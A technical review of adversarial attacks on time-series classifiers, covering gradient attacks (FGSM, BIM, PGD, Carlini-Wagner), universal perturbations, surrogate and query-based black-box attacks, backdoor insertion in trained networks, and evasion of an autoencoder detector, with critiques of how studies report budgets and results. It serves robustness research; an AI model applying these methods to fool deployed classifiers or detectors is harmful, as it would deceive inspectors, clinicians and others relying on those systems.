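# Adversarial attacks on time-series classifiers: the main types, and dynamic time warping as a test of similarity

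## Time-series classifiers and the choices that define an attack

A time-series classifier is a program that labels an ordered sequence of measurements, such as identifying a heart rhythm from an electrocardiogram, an activity from wrist-sensor readings, or a letter from the path of a pen. An adversarial attack alters the sequence, usually by a small amount, so that the program gives a wrong label even though the correct label has not changed. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied two of the image methods to time series and tested them on 85 datasets. In one example, their network correctly labelled a sample of coffee beans as Robusta from its spectrum, but after a small change to the curve it labelled them Arabica, the more valuable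 kind. A dishonest seller could use the same method to deceive a food inspector.

### Series, classifiers and archives

A univariate series of length T is an ordered list of T real numbers, X = (x₁, …, x_T). A multivariate series has several such lists, one per channel, over the same T steps. For example, BasicMotions is a public dataset of smartwatch recordings of people resting, walking, running or playing badminton. Each series has 100 steps and six channels of accelerometer and gyroscope readings. A classifier F learns from labelled series and then predicts labels for new ones.

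The traditional standard is the one-nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping (DTW). It uses DTW to measure the distance from a new series to each training series, then assigns the label of the closest. DTW can match a step in one series with an earlier or later step in the other, so two recordings of the same gesture at different speeds can still be close.

A convolutional neural network slides short filters along the series and responds where a learned pattern occurs. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a ResNet, a convolutional network with nine layers of these filters in three blocks. Within each block, the filters span 8, 5 and 3 steps. The network then averages the filter outputs over time and turns the averages into a probability for each label. A recurrent network processes the steps in order and keeps a running summary of them. A transformer weighs each part of the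 series against every other part, often after cutting the series into patches. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) counted 54 new multivariate classifiers in peer-reviewed publications of 2025. Sixteen were transformers and 12 were foundation models, which are pretrained on large collections of data or designed as a base for several tasks. Seven were convolutional and one was recurrent.

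On 25 datasets with published results, Middlehurst and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between ConvTran, a transformer, and HIVE-COTE 2.0, an older ensemble that combines several kinds of hand-designed features. But ConvTran is a neural network, so an attacker can use its gradient. The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each input value on the output. HIVE-COTE 2.0 relies partly on decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so an attack on them has to use trial queries or a stand-in model.

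Most studies use data from two public archives. The UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, holds univariate data. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes its growth from 16 datasets in 2002 to 128. The UEA archive, from the University of East Anglia, opened in 2018 with 30 multivariate datasets. In March 2026, Middlehurst and colleagues enlarged it to 133 problems under the name Multiverse. More than three quarters of the 133 come from motion sensors or medical signals such as brain recordings.

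The scaling and size of the datasets in these archives affect attack results. The curators z-normalised the older UCR datasets, shifting and scaling each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The limit of 0.1 per step used by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation. On raw sensor data, the same limit could be a much larger or smaller change relative to the variation in the series. Many datasets are also tiny. Beef has 30 test series, so one flipped prediction changes the accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

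The choice of datasets matters just as much. Dau and colleagues showed this with a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series. It beat the plain Euclidean baseline on all 20 of the datasets they hand-picked, but on the full set of 85 datasets at the time, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. Attack papers often report results on few datasets. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests its attack on three.

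### The definition and its hidden assumption

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, give the usual definition in a general form. An altered series X′ is an adversarial example of X, for a classifier F and a distance bound δ, if

DIST(X′, X) ≤ δ  and  F(X′) ≠ F(X).

DIST can be any distance. The second condition requires only that the prediction change. If the classifier mislabeled X to begin with, the change might correct the label, so a sound evaluation starts from series that the classifier labels correctly.

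Neither condition includes the true label of X′, so the definition makes sense only if every series within δ of X belongs to the same class as X. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state this assumption and show that it fails on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to keep the same answer when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. Within that limit, they redrew digits by hand until people assigned them to another class. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 12% of these images, because the guarantee prevented its answer from changing when the digit did.

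A better distance would help, but only to a limited extent. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for any input X, every input of the same class is closer to X than any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because the nearest-neighbour rule would label every input correctly if it used an aligned distance. The result covers DTW as well as the Euclidean distance, so researchers have to test on their own data whether a DTW bound preserves the label.

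People can usually tell whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, but they often cannot tell what an altered sensor trace shows. Hota, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Virtual Annotators for Time-series Physical Sensing Data*, note that people cannot identify an activity from raw motion-sensor data. Annotators therefore label the data from video or audio recorded at the same time, which an altered trace does not have. Heartbeats are an exception because cardiologists routinely read them. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, asked two specialists whether altered and original traces belonged to the same class.

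This problem is different from whether a change is visible. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) starts from the observation that people readily spot changes in a plotted curve. Even if they do, a person can see that a curve has changed without knowing which class it belongs to. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, add in words the condition that a valid adversarial example must still belong to the true class. From here on, "adversarial example" has this stricter sense.

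### Pointwise norms

The distance in the definition is most often a pointwise norm, which compares each step of one series with the same step of the other. For X = (1.0, 2.0, 3.0) and X′ = (1.0, 2.3, 2.6), the differences are 0, 0.3 and −0.4.

- The ℓ0 norm counts the changed steps: 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

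The perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on a pointwise norm. With ε = 0.45, this X′ is admissible under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2. The gap between the two norms widens as the series gets longer. A change of 0.1 at every step has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 at any length, but its ℓ2 norm is 0.1 × √T, or 0.5 for 25 steps and about 3.2 for 1,000. A budget therefore means very little unless the norm and the length of the series are also given.

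All pointwise norms penalise delay heavily. If a sharp peak arrives one step late, there is a large difference at both its old and new positions, although a cardiologist or a gesture-recognition engineer might see no important difference between the two series. Elastic distances such as DTW are designed to tolerate such shifts. The limit on an elastic distance is written δ to distinguish it from ε.

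### Five choices

Designing an attack means choosing the access it assumes, its goal, its search method, the shape of the change it makes to the input, and the distance that limits that change. A robustness claim is hard to interpret without knowing all five.

Access is white-box if the attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients, and black-box otherwise. The label can mislead because an attack may need different access at different stages. Baronov and colleagues, who present the problem as black-box, train a separate network, the generator, to produce a perturbation in a single pass. The finished generator needs no gradients from the target model, but in their basic version every training step passes gradients back through the target. A variant trains the generator on stored examples of another attack, and needs the target's gradients only to make those examples. An attacker with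 no access to the model at any stage could run neither version against it directly, and would have to train against a surrogate, a stand-in model of their own.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as making a fall look like sitting. The two are the same when a problem has only two classes, as 67 of the 133 Multiverse problems do, because there is only one wrong label. A success rate for targeted attacks on such data therefore doesn't show how hard it is to reach a chosen label among ten. An attacker may also want a universal attack, which is one perturbation that works on many different series.

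Search methods differ mainly in the information they use. Gradient methods follow the target's gradient. Query methods submit trial series to the target and keep the changes that help. Transfer methods attack a surrogate, and the result may also fool the target. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019), Karim and colleagues used a student network, trained to imitate the target, as the surrogate and trained a second network to generate the altered series. This let them attack classifiers that have no gradient, including the DTW nearest-neighbour rule.

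Attacks differ in how the attacker may change the series. The simplest add a small value to every time step. On heartbeat traces, Han and colleagues found that this left square-edged artefacts that no heart produces, so they averaged the change over neighbouring steps to remove them. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* confines the change mainly to the short segments that best separate the classes, and also works on frequencies. Belkhouja and Doppa apply a polynomial transformation to the whole series instead of adding values to it. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) edits the timing of a pen stroke without adding noise.

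The last choice is the distance, which determines which altered series are admissible. Besides pointwise norms, attackers have limited DTW distance and summary statistics such as the mean and standard deviation. The choices that define an attack can be combined fairly freely, so the families below overlap.

| Family | How it works | Choice that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Moves each value in the direction that raises the classifier's loss | Search |
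| Optimisation | Trades a small change against misclassification in one formula | Search |
| Query | Tries changes and keeps those that move the output the right way | Access, search |
| Transfer | Attacks a surrogate, then sends the result to the target | Access |
| Generator | Trains a network that outputs the change in one or a few passes | Search |
| Universal | Finds one change that works on many series | Goal |
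| Smooth | Spreads the change over neighbouring steps | Shape |
| Local or frequency-limited | Restricts the change to chosen segments or frequencies | Shape |
| Temporal editing | Alters when points occur | Shape |
| Statistical | Holds summary statistics close to those of the original | Distance |
| Time-warping | Holds the DTW distance to the original below δ | Distance |

*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a January preprint that reviews 127 papers, divides the field differently. Its four dimensions are the application and its sensor, the perturbation strategy, the temporal scope and the physical realisability of the attack. It discusses the attacker's knowledge and goal separately. "Perturbation strategy" combines search and shape, so its categories can overlap. For example, an attack that uses the gradient to alter selected frequencies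 is both gradient-based and frequency-domain. Temporal scope corresponds to part of what the table calls shape, but the survey uses "global" for a universal perturbation, while other papers use it for a change that covers the whole series. The survey treats norms and DTW as constraints and has no dimension for distance, which is reasonable for a catalogue but doesn't help a reader judge whether a DTW limit can be trusted.

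The survey's scheme is better than the five choices on physical realisability, which concerns how the altered numbers would get into the classifier. Most attacks assume that the attacker can write to the input. The survey distinguishes these from attacks that respect the limits of a real sensor in simulation, and from attacks carried out on hardware. It found hardware demonstrations for WiFi and radar sensing but none for wearable motion sensors. Its scope is wide, however. Of the 127 papers, 42 deal with general time-series classification and activity recognition, and 23 concern reinforcement learning, where a program learns a sequence of decisions from rewards.

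An attacker can also act before the classifier is in use. In a typical backdoor attack, as *TimeGuard* (2026) describes it, the attacker puts a few altered series into the training data, and the trained model behaves normally until a trigger pattern appears in its input. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) uses a generative network to fit the trigger to each series. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can modify a trained model but has none of its training data, so its attack is not data poisoning in the strict sense. The attacker takes an unrelated dataset, uses targeted adversarial attacks to push its series into each of the model's classes, adds a trigger to copies of them, and continues training the model on both sets. Averaged over eight UCR datasets and four networks, a fixed trigger produced the chosen label in 86.3% of cases, while accuracy on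 clean series fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. The trigger does not explain all of that success. On the dataset TwoPatterns, one network reached 100% trigger success while its clean accuracy dropped from 100% to 25.9%, about what one would expect if it gave the chosen label to nearly every series. Defending against backdoors means protecting the training data and the stored model, which is a separate problem. The attacks in the following sections all change the input to an already trained classifier.

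## Attacking with the model's gradient

Training a neural network and attacking it both use the gradient of the loss J, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the right label. A white-box attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker's gradient, ∇J(X, y), has one entry per time step, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the input value at that step rises.

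### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack uses the gradient once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it for images as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y)).

The sign function turns each positive entry into +1 and each negative entry into −1, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε. This is the largest change the ℓ∞ limit allows at each time step, and if the loss is linear near X, no other change within the limit raises it more. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the wanted label and subtracts the second term instead of adding it. The attack has one setting, ε, and needs one backward pass through the network.

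A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each value of the series by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and picks class A if the total score is positive and class B if it is negative. With ε = 0.1, the attacker moves each value against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per step. The total is 0.24 for a series of 24 steps and 3 for a series of 300. If the original score was 1, the attack changes the label of the long series but not the short one. The attacker would need an ε above about 0.42 to flip the short series, but only above about 0.033 to flip the long one. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.17 over 300 steps, because its effects mostly cancel.

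In the example, the original score stays fixed as the series grows. In practice, a longer series may contain more evidence for the right class, which raises the score the attacker has to overcome. Networks that average over time, such as the ResNet described earlier, also cancel part of the build-up.

Researchers disagree about how linear real networks are. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the vulnerability to networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this linearity assumption on networks made of many linear pieces, and found that the path from an input to its FGSM version crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found that the target label's score changes almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with a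 correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true, because a score that bends slightly at many points can still follow a nearly straight line. The linear example is a fair guide to how small changes add up, but it can't be used to predict the ε at which a given network will fail.

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

The basic iterative method (BIM), which many papers call iterative FGSM or iFGSM, recomputes the gradient after each small move. Starting from X′₀ = X, it repeats

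X′ᵢ₊₁ = clip(X′ᵢ + α · sign(∇J(X′ᵢ, y))),

where "clip" brings any value that has strayed too far back into the range from xₜ − ε to xₜ + ε. It has three settings: the budget ε, the step size α and the number of iterations I. If α × I is smaller than ε, the attack stops before it can use its budget. If α is close to ε, it behaves much like FGSM.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it from several starts and keep the best result. Projection replaces a series that exceeds the budget with the nearest one within it. Under ℓ∞ this is the same clipping as in BIM, and under ℓ2 the whole change is shrunk until its length is ε. A random start makes little difference if it is too close to the original series. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, allowed changes of up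 to 0.1 but drew starting points within 0.001 of the original, so the PGD attack was nearly the same as the BIM attack.

Small steps help because the gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. On FordA, a dataset of engine-noise recordings with 500 time steps each, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that FGSM stopped working at large values of ε, while BIM reduced accuracy to almost zero.

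### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for an error. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change that causes one. For a target label k, its ℓ2 version finds the perturbation p that minimises

‖p‖₂² + c · f(X + p),  with f(X′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₖ Zᵢ(X′) − Zₖ(X′), −κ ).

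Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. The function f is positive as long as some other label has a higher score than the target label.

- **c** sets how much misclassification counts against size. If it is too small, the best solution is to change almost nothing. If it is too large, the search rushes towards an error and ends with a bigger change than it needed. On handwritten digits the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. A binary search finds the smallest c that works.
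- **κ** is the lead that the target label must reach. At 0 a bare win is enough. A higher value gives a more confident error at the price of a larger change.
- **The step size and number of iterations** control the optimiser. The original experiments used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 iterations each.

For an untargeted attack, the original label replaces the target and the difference changes sign, so the attack can succeed with any other label. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library's manual, describes both versions. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) warns that the attack is often much slower than others and suggests keeping c fixed to save time.

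The original attack was designed for images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and it uses a change of variables to keep them in that range. A time series has no such natural range. Image code with its limits left at 0 and 1 would cut off every negative value of a z-normalised series, so the attacker should use the sensor's real range instead.

In the linear example with 300 steps and a score of 1, the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary has a length of 0.58, or 0.033 per step. FGSM at ε = 0.1 makes a change three times that long. On image networks, the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack found changes at most half as large as those from earlier attacks on most tests. Under ℓ∞, Carlini-Wagner was only slightly better than iterated gradient steps, so BIM or PGD is more practical there.

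*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) also attacked three kinds of classifier on UCR data and found that Carlini-Wagner did the most damage. But Carlini-Wagner sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so comparing it with FGSM or PGD is fair only when the perturbations are the same size. Later attacks replace its Euclidean term with a form of DTW.

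### The 2019 study on 85 datasets

The field started with Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who attacked their ResNet with FGSM and BIM on 85 UCR datasets. They set ε = 0.1, following the image papers, and left BIM's other settings at the CleverHans defaults. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. These appear to be percentage points, because the 56.7% reduction they report for FGSM on the Beef dataset matches 17 of its 30 test series.

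Attacks on the same network with the same budget can give different results. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues pushed each series away from the label that the network predicted, without using the true label. Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, attacked the same trained networks at the same ε but pushed away from the true label. On Beef, their FGSM left an accuracy of 13.3%, compared with the 20% implied by the earlier study's figures, and their BIM left 0% instead of 10%. The choice of label is a likely reason, because pushing the network away from a wrong prediction can correct it.

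Three of the six datasets hardest to attack (CBF, TwoPatterns and synthetic_control) contain simulated series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that the designers of these datasets made the classes differ in ways people can easily see, so that small changes are not enough to fool a classifier. In tests by Rathore and colleagues, accuracy on the three datasets was still 83.7%, 96.7% and 94% after BIM. FGSM also had little effect on DiatomSizeReduction, but the network for that dataset was right only 30% of the time before the attack.

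ItalyPowerDemand, which has the shortest series in the archive at 24 steps, was the second hardest to attack. The one series the study plots from it needed an ε of at least 0.3. This fits the linear example, but length explains only part of the difference. In tests by Rathore and colleagues, BIM cut accuracy from 74.7% to 0% on DistalPhalanxTW, a dataset of hand-bone outlines with 80 steps, but by 3.3 points on TwoPatterns, which has 128 steps.

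The 2019 study did not test whether the altered series kept their true labels. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation probably does not turn a kettle's electricity use into a toaster's, but a winter day's power demand may no longer be recognisable as such after each of its 24 values has moved by 0.3. The average reductions therefore count every answer that differs from the original label as wrong, even though some may be correct for the altered series.

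### Universal perturbations

The attacks so far compute a new change for each series. A universal perturbation, U, is a single pattern that the attacker can compute in advance and add to any series. Rathore and colleagues adapted a method for images to compute U. They start with U = 0 and go through the training series one at a time, skipping any that the network already gets wrong or on which FGSM cannot fool it. If adding U to a series does not fool the network, they find the smallest extra move along the gradient that does, add it to U, and clip U to ±ε. They repeat this until U fools the network on 90% of the series or they have gone through the data ten times.

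At ε = 0.1, the pattern lowered test accuracy on 45 of 54 datasets with more than two classes. On Fish, it reduced accuracy from 97.7% to 13.1%, almost as low as FGSM's 12.6%, and a pattern made with less than a tenth of the training data caused errors on 70% of test series. The pattern had almost no effect on CBF, TwoPatterns and synthetic_control.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that untargeted universal perturbations on images generally push most inputs towards one common label. The results on SmallKitchenAppliances are consistent with this. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 33.3%. The dataset has three equally common classes, so a network that gave every series the same label would also score 33.3%. A table of predicted labels would show whether this happened.

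Archive series also make the attack easier because they are already cut to a fixed length, so the pattern always starts at step 1. On a live sensor stream, the attacker may not know where the classifier's next window begins. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) therefore trains a pattern that can play in a loop and work from any starting point.

### Results on newer architectures

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the attacks still work on newer networks, including transformers. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) attacked four networks on six UCR datasets: a convolutional network, a recurrent network, the transformer PatchTST, and the state-space model S4, which carries a compact summary of the past from step to step. Before the attack, nearly all had F1 scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Plain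 iFGSM reduced the average score to 0.14.

Baronov and colleagues trained a generator for their own attack and used FGSM and a ten-step iFGSM as baselines, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4. The table gives the percentage of test series whose predicted label changed, first under FGSM and then under iFGSM.

| Dataset | LSTM (recurrent) | PatchTST (transformer) | ResCNN (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|
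| PowerCons | 36.1 → 11.3 | 38.2 → 67.4 | 38.2 → 88.7 |
| GunPoint | 53.3 → 82.0 | 87.6 → 96.9 | 6.4 → 98.9 |
| Strawberry | 82.4 → 87.3 | 62.9 → 89.3 | 22.7 → 96.9 |

ResCNN would have seemed robust on GunPoint if tested only with FGSM, but iFGSM, which took ten smaller steps, changed nearly every prediction. iFGSM did worse than FGSM against the LSTM on PowerCons. The gradient search failed there even though the LSTM was vulnerable, since one of the trained generators changed 67.4% of its predictions.

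Han's results need the same caution. On the 128 UCR datasets, the convolutional network InceptionTime had an average accuracy of 82.3%. At a limit of 0.1, its accuracy fell to 48.6% under FGSM, 45.3% under BIM, 44.6% under Carlini-Wagner and 43.7% under PGD. Oddly, 1,000 iterations of PGD lowered accuracy only 4.9 points more than a single FGSM step. At the same limit, BIM reduced the older ResNet's accuracy to below 20% on 42 of the 54 datasets that Rathore and colleagues used. InceptionTime may be much more robust, or the search may have stalled, as can happen when a network's predictions are so confident that its gradient rounds to zero. For Carlini-Wagner, Han fixed c at 0.00001. In the original formula, a value that small would give misclassification almost no weight, but some formulas multiply the size of the change by c instead, so anyone repeating the test should check which one the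 code uses.

For pretrained time-series models, the closest evidence comes from forecasting. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) found that PGD generally did more damage than black-box attacks, and that larger models tended to be more vulnerable to gradient attacks. Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability to black-box attacks. Some models, such as Chronos, first round their inputs to a fixed set of values, which limits the gradient an attacker can use. If PGD does little damage to such a model, that is weak evidence of robustness until a black-box attack has also failed. It is not yet known whether these patterns hold for classification.

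### How the attacks go wrong on series

FGSM adds +ε or −ε at every time step. Whenever the sign changes between neighbouring steps, the added signal jumps by 2ε, so the perturbation looks like an irregular square wave. BIM and PGD can produce intermediate values, but nothing in their formulas makes neighbouring changes similar. On a smooth curve the result is visible jitter, which smoother perturbations directly address. Sokerin and colleagues trained a second network to detect altered series, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.76 against plain iFGSM. In contrast, *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* shows FGSM and PGD curves that overlap the original so closely that a person could not tell them apart. How visible the change is depends on ε, the scale of the plot and how noisy the original data were.

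Budgets are also hard to compare because ε does not mean the same thing in every paper. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use it to limit the total change, but in the iFGSM formula that Sokerin and colleagues give, it is the size of one step. That formula has no clipping, so forty steps of 0.05, the largest size they tried, could add up to a change of 2.

In multivariate data, channels may have different units, so the same ε could be negligible for an accelerometer and very large for a gyroscope. A sensible remedy is to set each channel's limit as a fraction of its standard deviation and to report that fraction. This does not correct for differences in the number of values per series. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) used ε = 0.1 for gradient attacks on six UEA datasets. An ERing series has 260 values (65 steps × 4 channels), while a Cricket series has 7,182 (1,197 steps × 6 channels).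 In the linear example, the same ε would move the score by 2.6 for ERing and by 72 for Cricket.

Results at a single ε can overstate or understate a classifier's robustness. At ε = 0.1, the classifier appears robust on ItalyPowerDemand but highly vulnerable on FordA. Detection also depends on ε. Kocal and colleagues looked for FGSM noise with a wavelet transform, which picks out short bursts of high frequency. They detected 92.7% of attacked series at ε = 0.1 but only 44% at 0.01. High attack success at one ε and low detectability at another do not show that an attack can achieve both at once.

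Plotting accuracy against ε avoids this and also tests the attack. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so a competent attack should never do worse as ε grows. Rathore and colleagues found that on the Car dataset accuracy sometimes rose slightly beyond a certain ε, even under BIM. When accuracy rises like this, the attacker should try more iterations, smaller steps or new random starts before concluding that the classifier has any robustness.

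## Attacking without the model's gradient

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradient has three main options: copy the target and attack the copy, send trial series to the target and learn from its outputs, or train a generator in advance. These options differ in what the attacker needs from the target and when.

| Route | Needed in advance | Needed for each attacked series |
|---|---|---|
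| Surrogate | Similar series, with the target's label for each | Nothing from the target |
| Score queries | Nothing | Often hundreds of queries that return scores |
| Generator trained through the target | Labelled series, and the target's gradient at every training step | Nothing from the target |
| Generator trained on stored attacks | A set of finished attacks, usually made with gradients | Nothing from the target |

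A score is a number the model assigns to each label, such as its probability. Many deployed systems return only the predicted label, so the second route can't be used in its usual form.

### Surrogates

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim and colleagues first collect the target classifier's label for each series in a set that the classifier did not train on. They then train a small convolutional network, the student, to give the same labels, which is known as distillation. Finally, they train an adversarial transformation network (ATN) against the student. An ATN takes a series and outputs an altered version, and theirs also receives the gradient of the student's probability for the label the attacker wants.

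The ATN, G, learns by minimising

L = β · d(G(X), X) + d(S(G(X)), r(S(X))),

where S gives the student's label probabilities and d is a Euclidean loss. The first term penalises large changes. The second pulls the student's output towards r(S(X)), in which the wanted label narrowly wins. To compute r, the attacker sets the wanted label's probability to 1.5 times the highest one and rescales. If the student gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the attacker wants the second label, the goal becomes 0.4 and 0.6. Karim and colleagues tried five values of β, from 0.1 down to 0.00001. A smaller β allows larger changes, and there is no fixed budget ε.

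The student makes it possible to attack the one-nearest-neighbour DTW classifier, which has no useful gradient because most tiny changes to the input leave the closest training series the same. For attackers with more access, Karim and colleagues also turn the classifier's distances into probabilities. They take the DTW distance to the nearest training series of each class, reverse the sign and apply the softmax function. Distances of 2 and 3 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the nearest class always has the highest probability. They call the attack that uses these probabilities white-box, although it still relies on a student.

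In this attack, DTW is part of the classifier under attack and does not limit the perturbation. The size penalty compares each step only with the same step of the original. The results therefore give no evidence on whether a small DTW distance preserves the true label.

Karim and colleagues tested the attack on 42 UCR datasets of sensor and medical signals. They also attacked a fully convolutional network (FCN) with three layers of filters, both directly and through a student. Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, repeated the tests on 18 multivariate datasets. Their DTW classifier computes a separate distance for each channel and adds them up. The table shows how many correctly classified series changed label in one of the 42 datasets, which contains recordings of fetal heartbeats, and in all 18 multivariate datasets combined. MSE is the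 mean squared change per time step on the heartbeat data.

| Target and route | Fetal heartbeats | MSE | 18 multivariate datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, attacked directly | 915 | 0.021 | 3,018 |
| FCN, student trained on its labels | 28 | 0.084 | 245 |
| DTW, student trained on its labels | 758 | 0.101 | 1,015 |
| DTW, student also given probabilities | 760 | 0.092 | 858 |

The attack on the FCN was much weaker when it went through a student model. On the heartbeat data, it fooled the FCN on 28 series instead of 915, although the mean squared change was four times as large. The direct attack fooled the FCN on more series in 37 of the 42 UCR datasets.

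Both studies conclude that the DTW classifier is more robust than the FCN, but this depends on the attacker having the FCN's gradient. When the attacker had only the target's output labels, the DTW classifier made more errors than the FCN on 32 of the 42 datasets. A defender who chose DTW because it has no gradient would therefore gain little against this attack. The DTW classifier may have made more errors because DTW tolerates changes in timing but not in the measured values, which the ATN alters.

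The changes were also large. On a z-normalised series, FGSM at ε = 0.1 has an MSE of 0.01. An MSE of 0.1 is ten times larger and means a typical change of about a third of a standard deviation at each step. Neither study examined whether a series changed this much still belonged to its class.

The counts are hard to turn into success rates. Harford and colleagues write that they trained and counted on half of each test set, but half of ArticularyWordRecognition's 300 test series is 150, and they report 223 fooled series. The counts also depend on which label the attack aims for. On the dataset Trace, Karim and colleagues' direct attack on the FCN fooled one series when aimed at class 1 and 37 when aimed at class 2.

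Some of the students had very little training data. The AtrialFibrillation test set has 15 series, so a student trained on half of it had seven or eight, spread over three classes. An attacker who can collect more unlabelled series and label them with the target model could probably build a much better copy.

### Queries

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient by trial. Let r(X) be the score that the attacker wants to raise. Adding a small amount η to one value and querying again gives

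gradient at step t ≈ (r(X + η at step t) − r(X)) / η.

This takes one query for every value in the series, plus one for the original. Methods developed for images, such as SPSA and AutoZOOM, use fewer queries by changing all values at once in a random direction and averaging over several directions, but the estimate is noisier. Suppose the score is x₁ · x₂, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The true gradient is (1, 3). Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same small amount gives an estimate of (−2, 2), which has the wrong sign for x₁. Raising both gives (4, 4). In this case the average of the two equals the true gradient, but a series with hundreds of values needs many more directions.

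The size of η also affects the gradient estimate. In *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested ZOO, an image attack that changes one value at a time by η = 0.0001. They found that ZOO often measured no change in the output and so estimated a gradient of zero. Their version starts with a large η and reduces it if the estimate is zero. Together with two other variants, it raised success rates by up to 51% and cut queries by up to 25% across ten pairings of dataset and network.

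Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, estimate the gradient one value at a time, but only at the time steps that matter most. Their attack, BlackTreeS, finds these steps with a tree search. It divides the series into large regions, shifts each whole region, and keeps those that affect the score most. It then splits these into four and repeats the process until single steps remain. The attack estimates the gradient at 20 such steps and changes their values. If the classifier still doesn't give the target label, the attack looks for 20 more steps, up to a limit of 100.

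Their main test used UWave, a dataset of hand gestures, each with 315 steps and three channels, or 945 values. Probing every value would take 945 queries per round. Their formula, which leaves out constant factors, gives about 330 queries for the tree search and another 60 for the gradients at the chosen steps. They report this bound but no measured query counts.

Ding and colleagues restrict the number of changed steps to avoid detection. The detector they use is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal series. It rebuilds unusual series badly, so a large error suggests an attack. On UWave they found that a change had to have an ℓ2 length below 0.08 to escape. Spread evenly over all 945 values, that allows 0.0026 per value. Concentrated on 19 values, it allows 0.018, or seven times as much. (Ding and colleagues put the gain at about fifty times, but the ℓ2 length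 grows with the square root of the number of changed values.)

The next table shows the percentage of UWave series that each attack moved to a chosen wrong label at ε = 0.3. "Substitute" is a surrogate attack. BiRNN is a recurrent network that reads the series in both directions, and DynamicConv is the self-attention model in the test. The averages also include two other networks.

| Attack | BiRNN | CNN | DynamicConv | Average success | Average detected |
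|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with gradients | 22.7 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| Substitute | 2.3 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 99.8 |
| SPSA | 14.8 | 98.9 | 51.1 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
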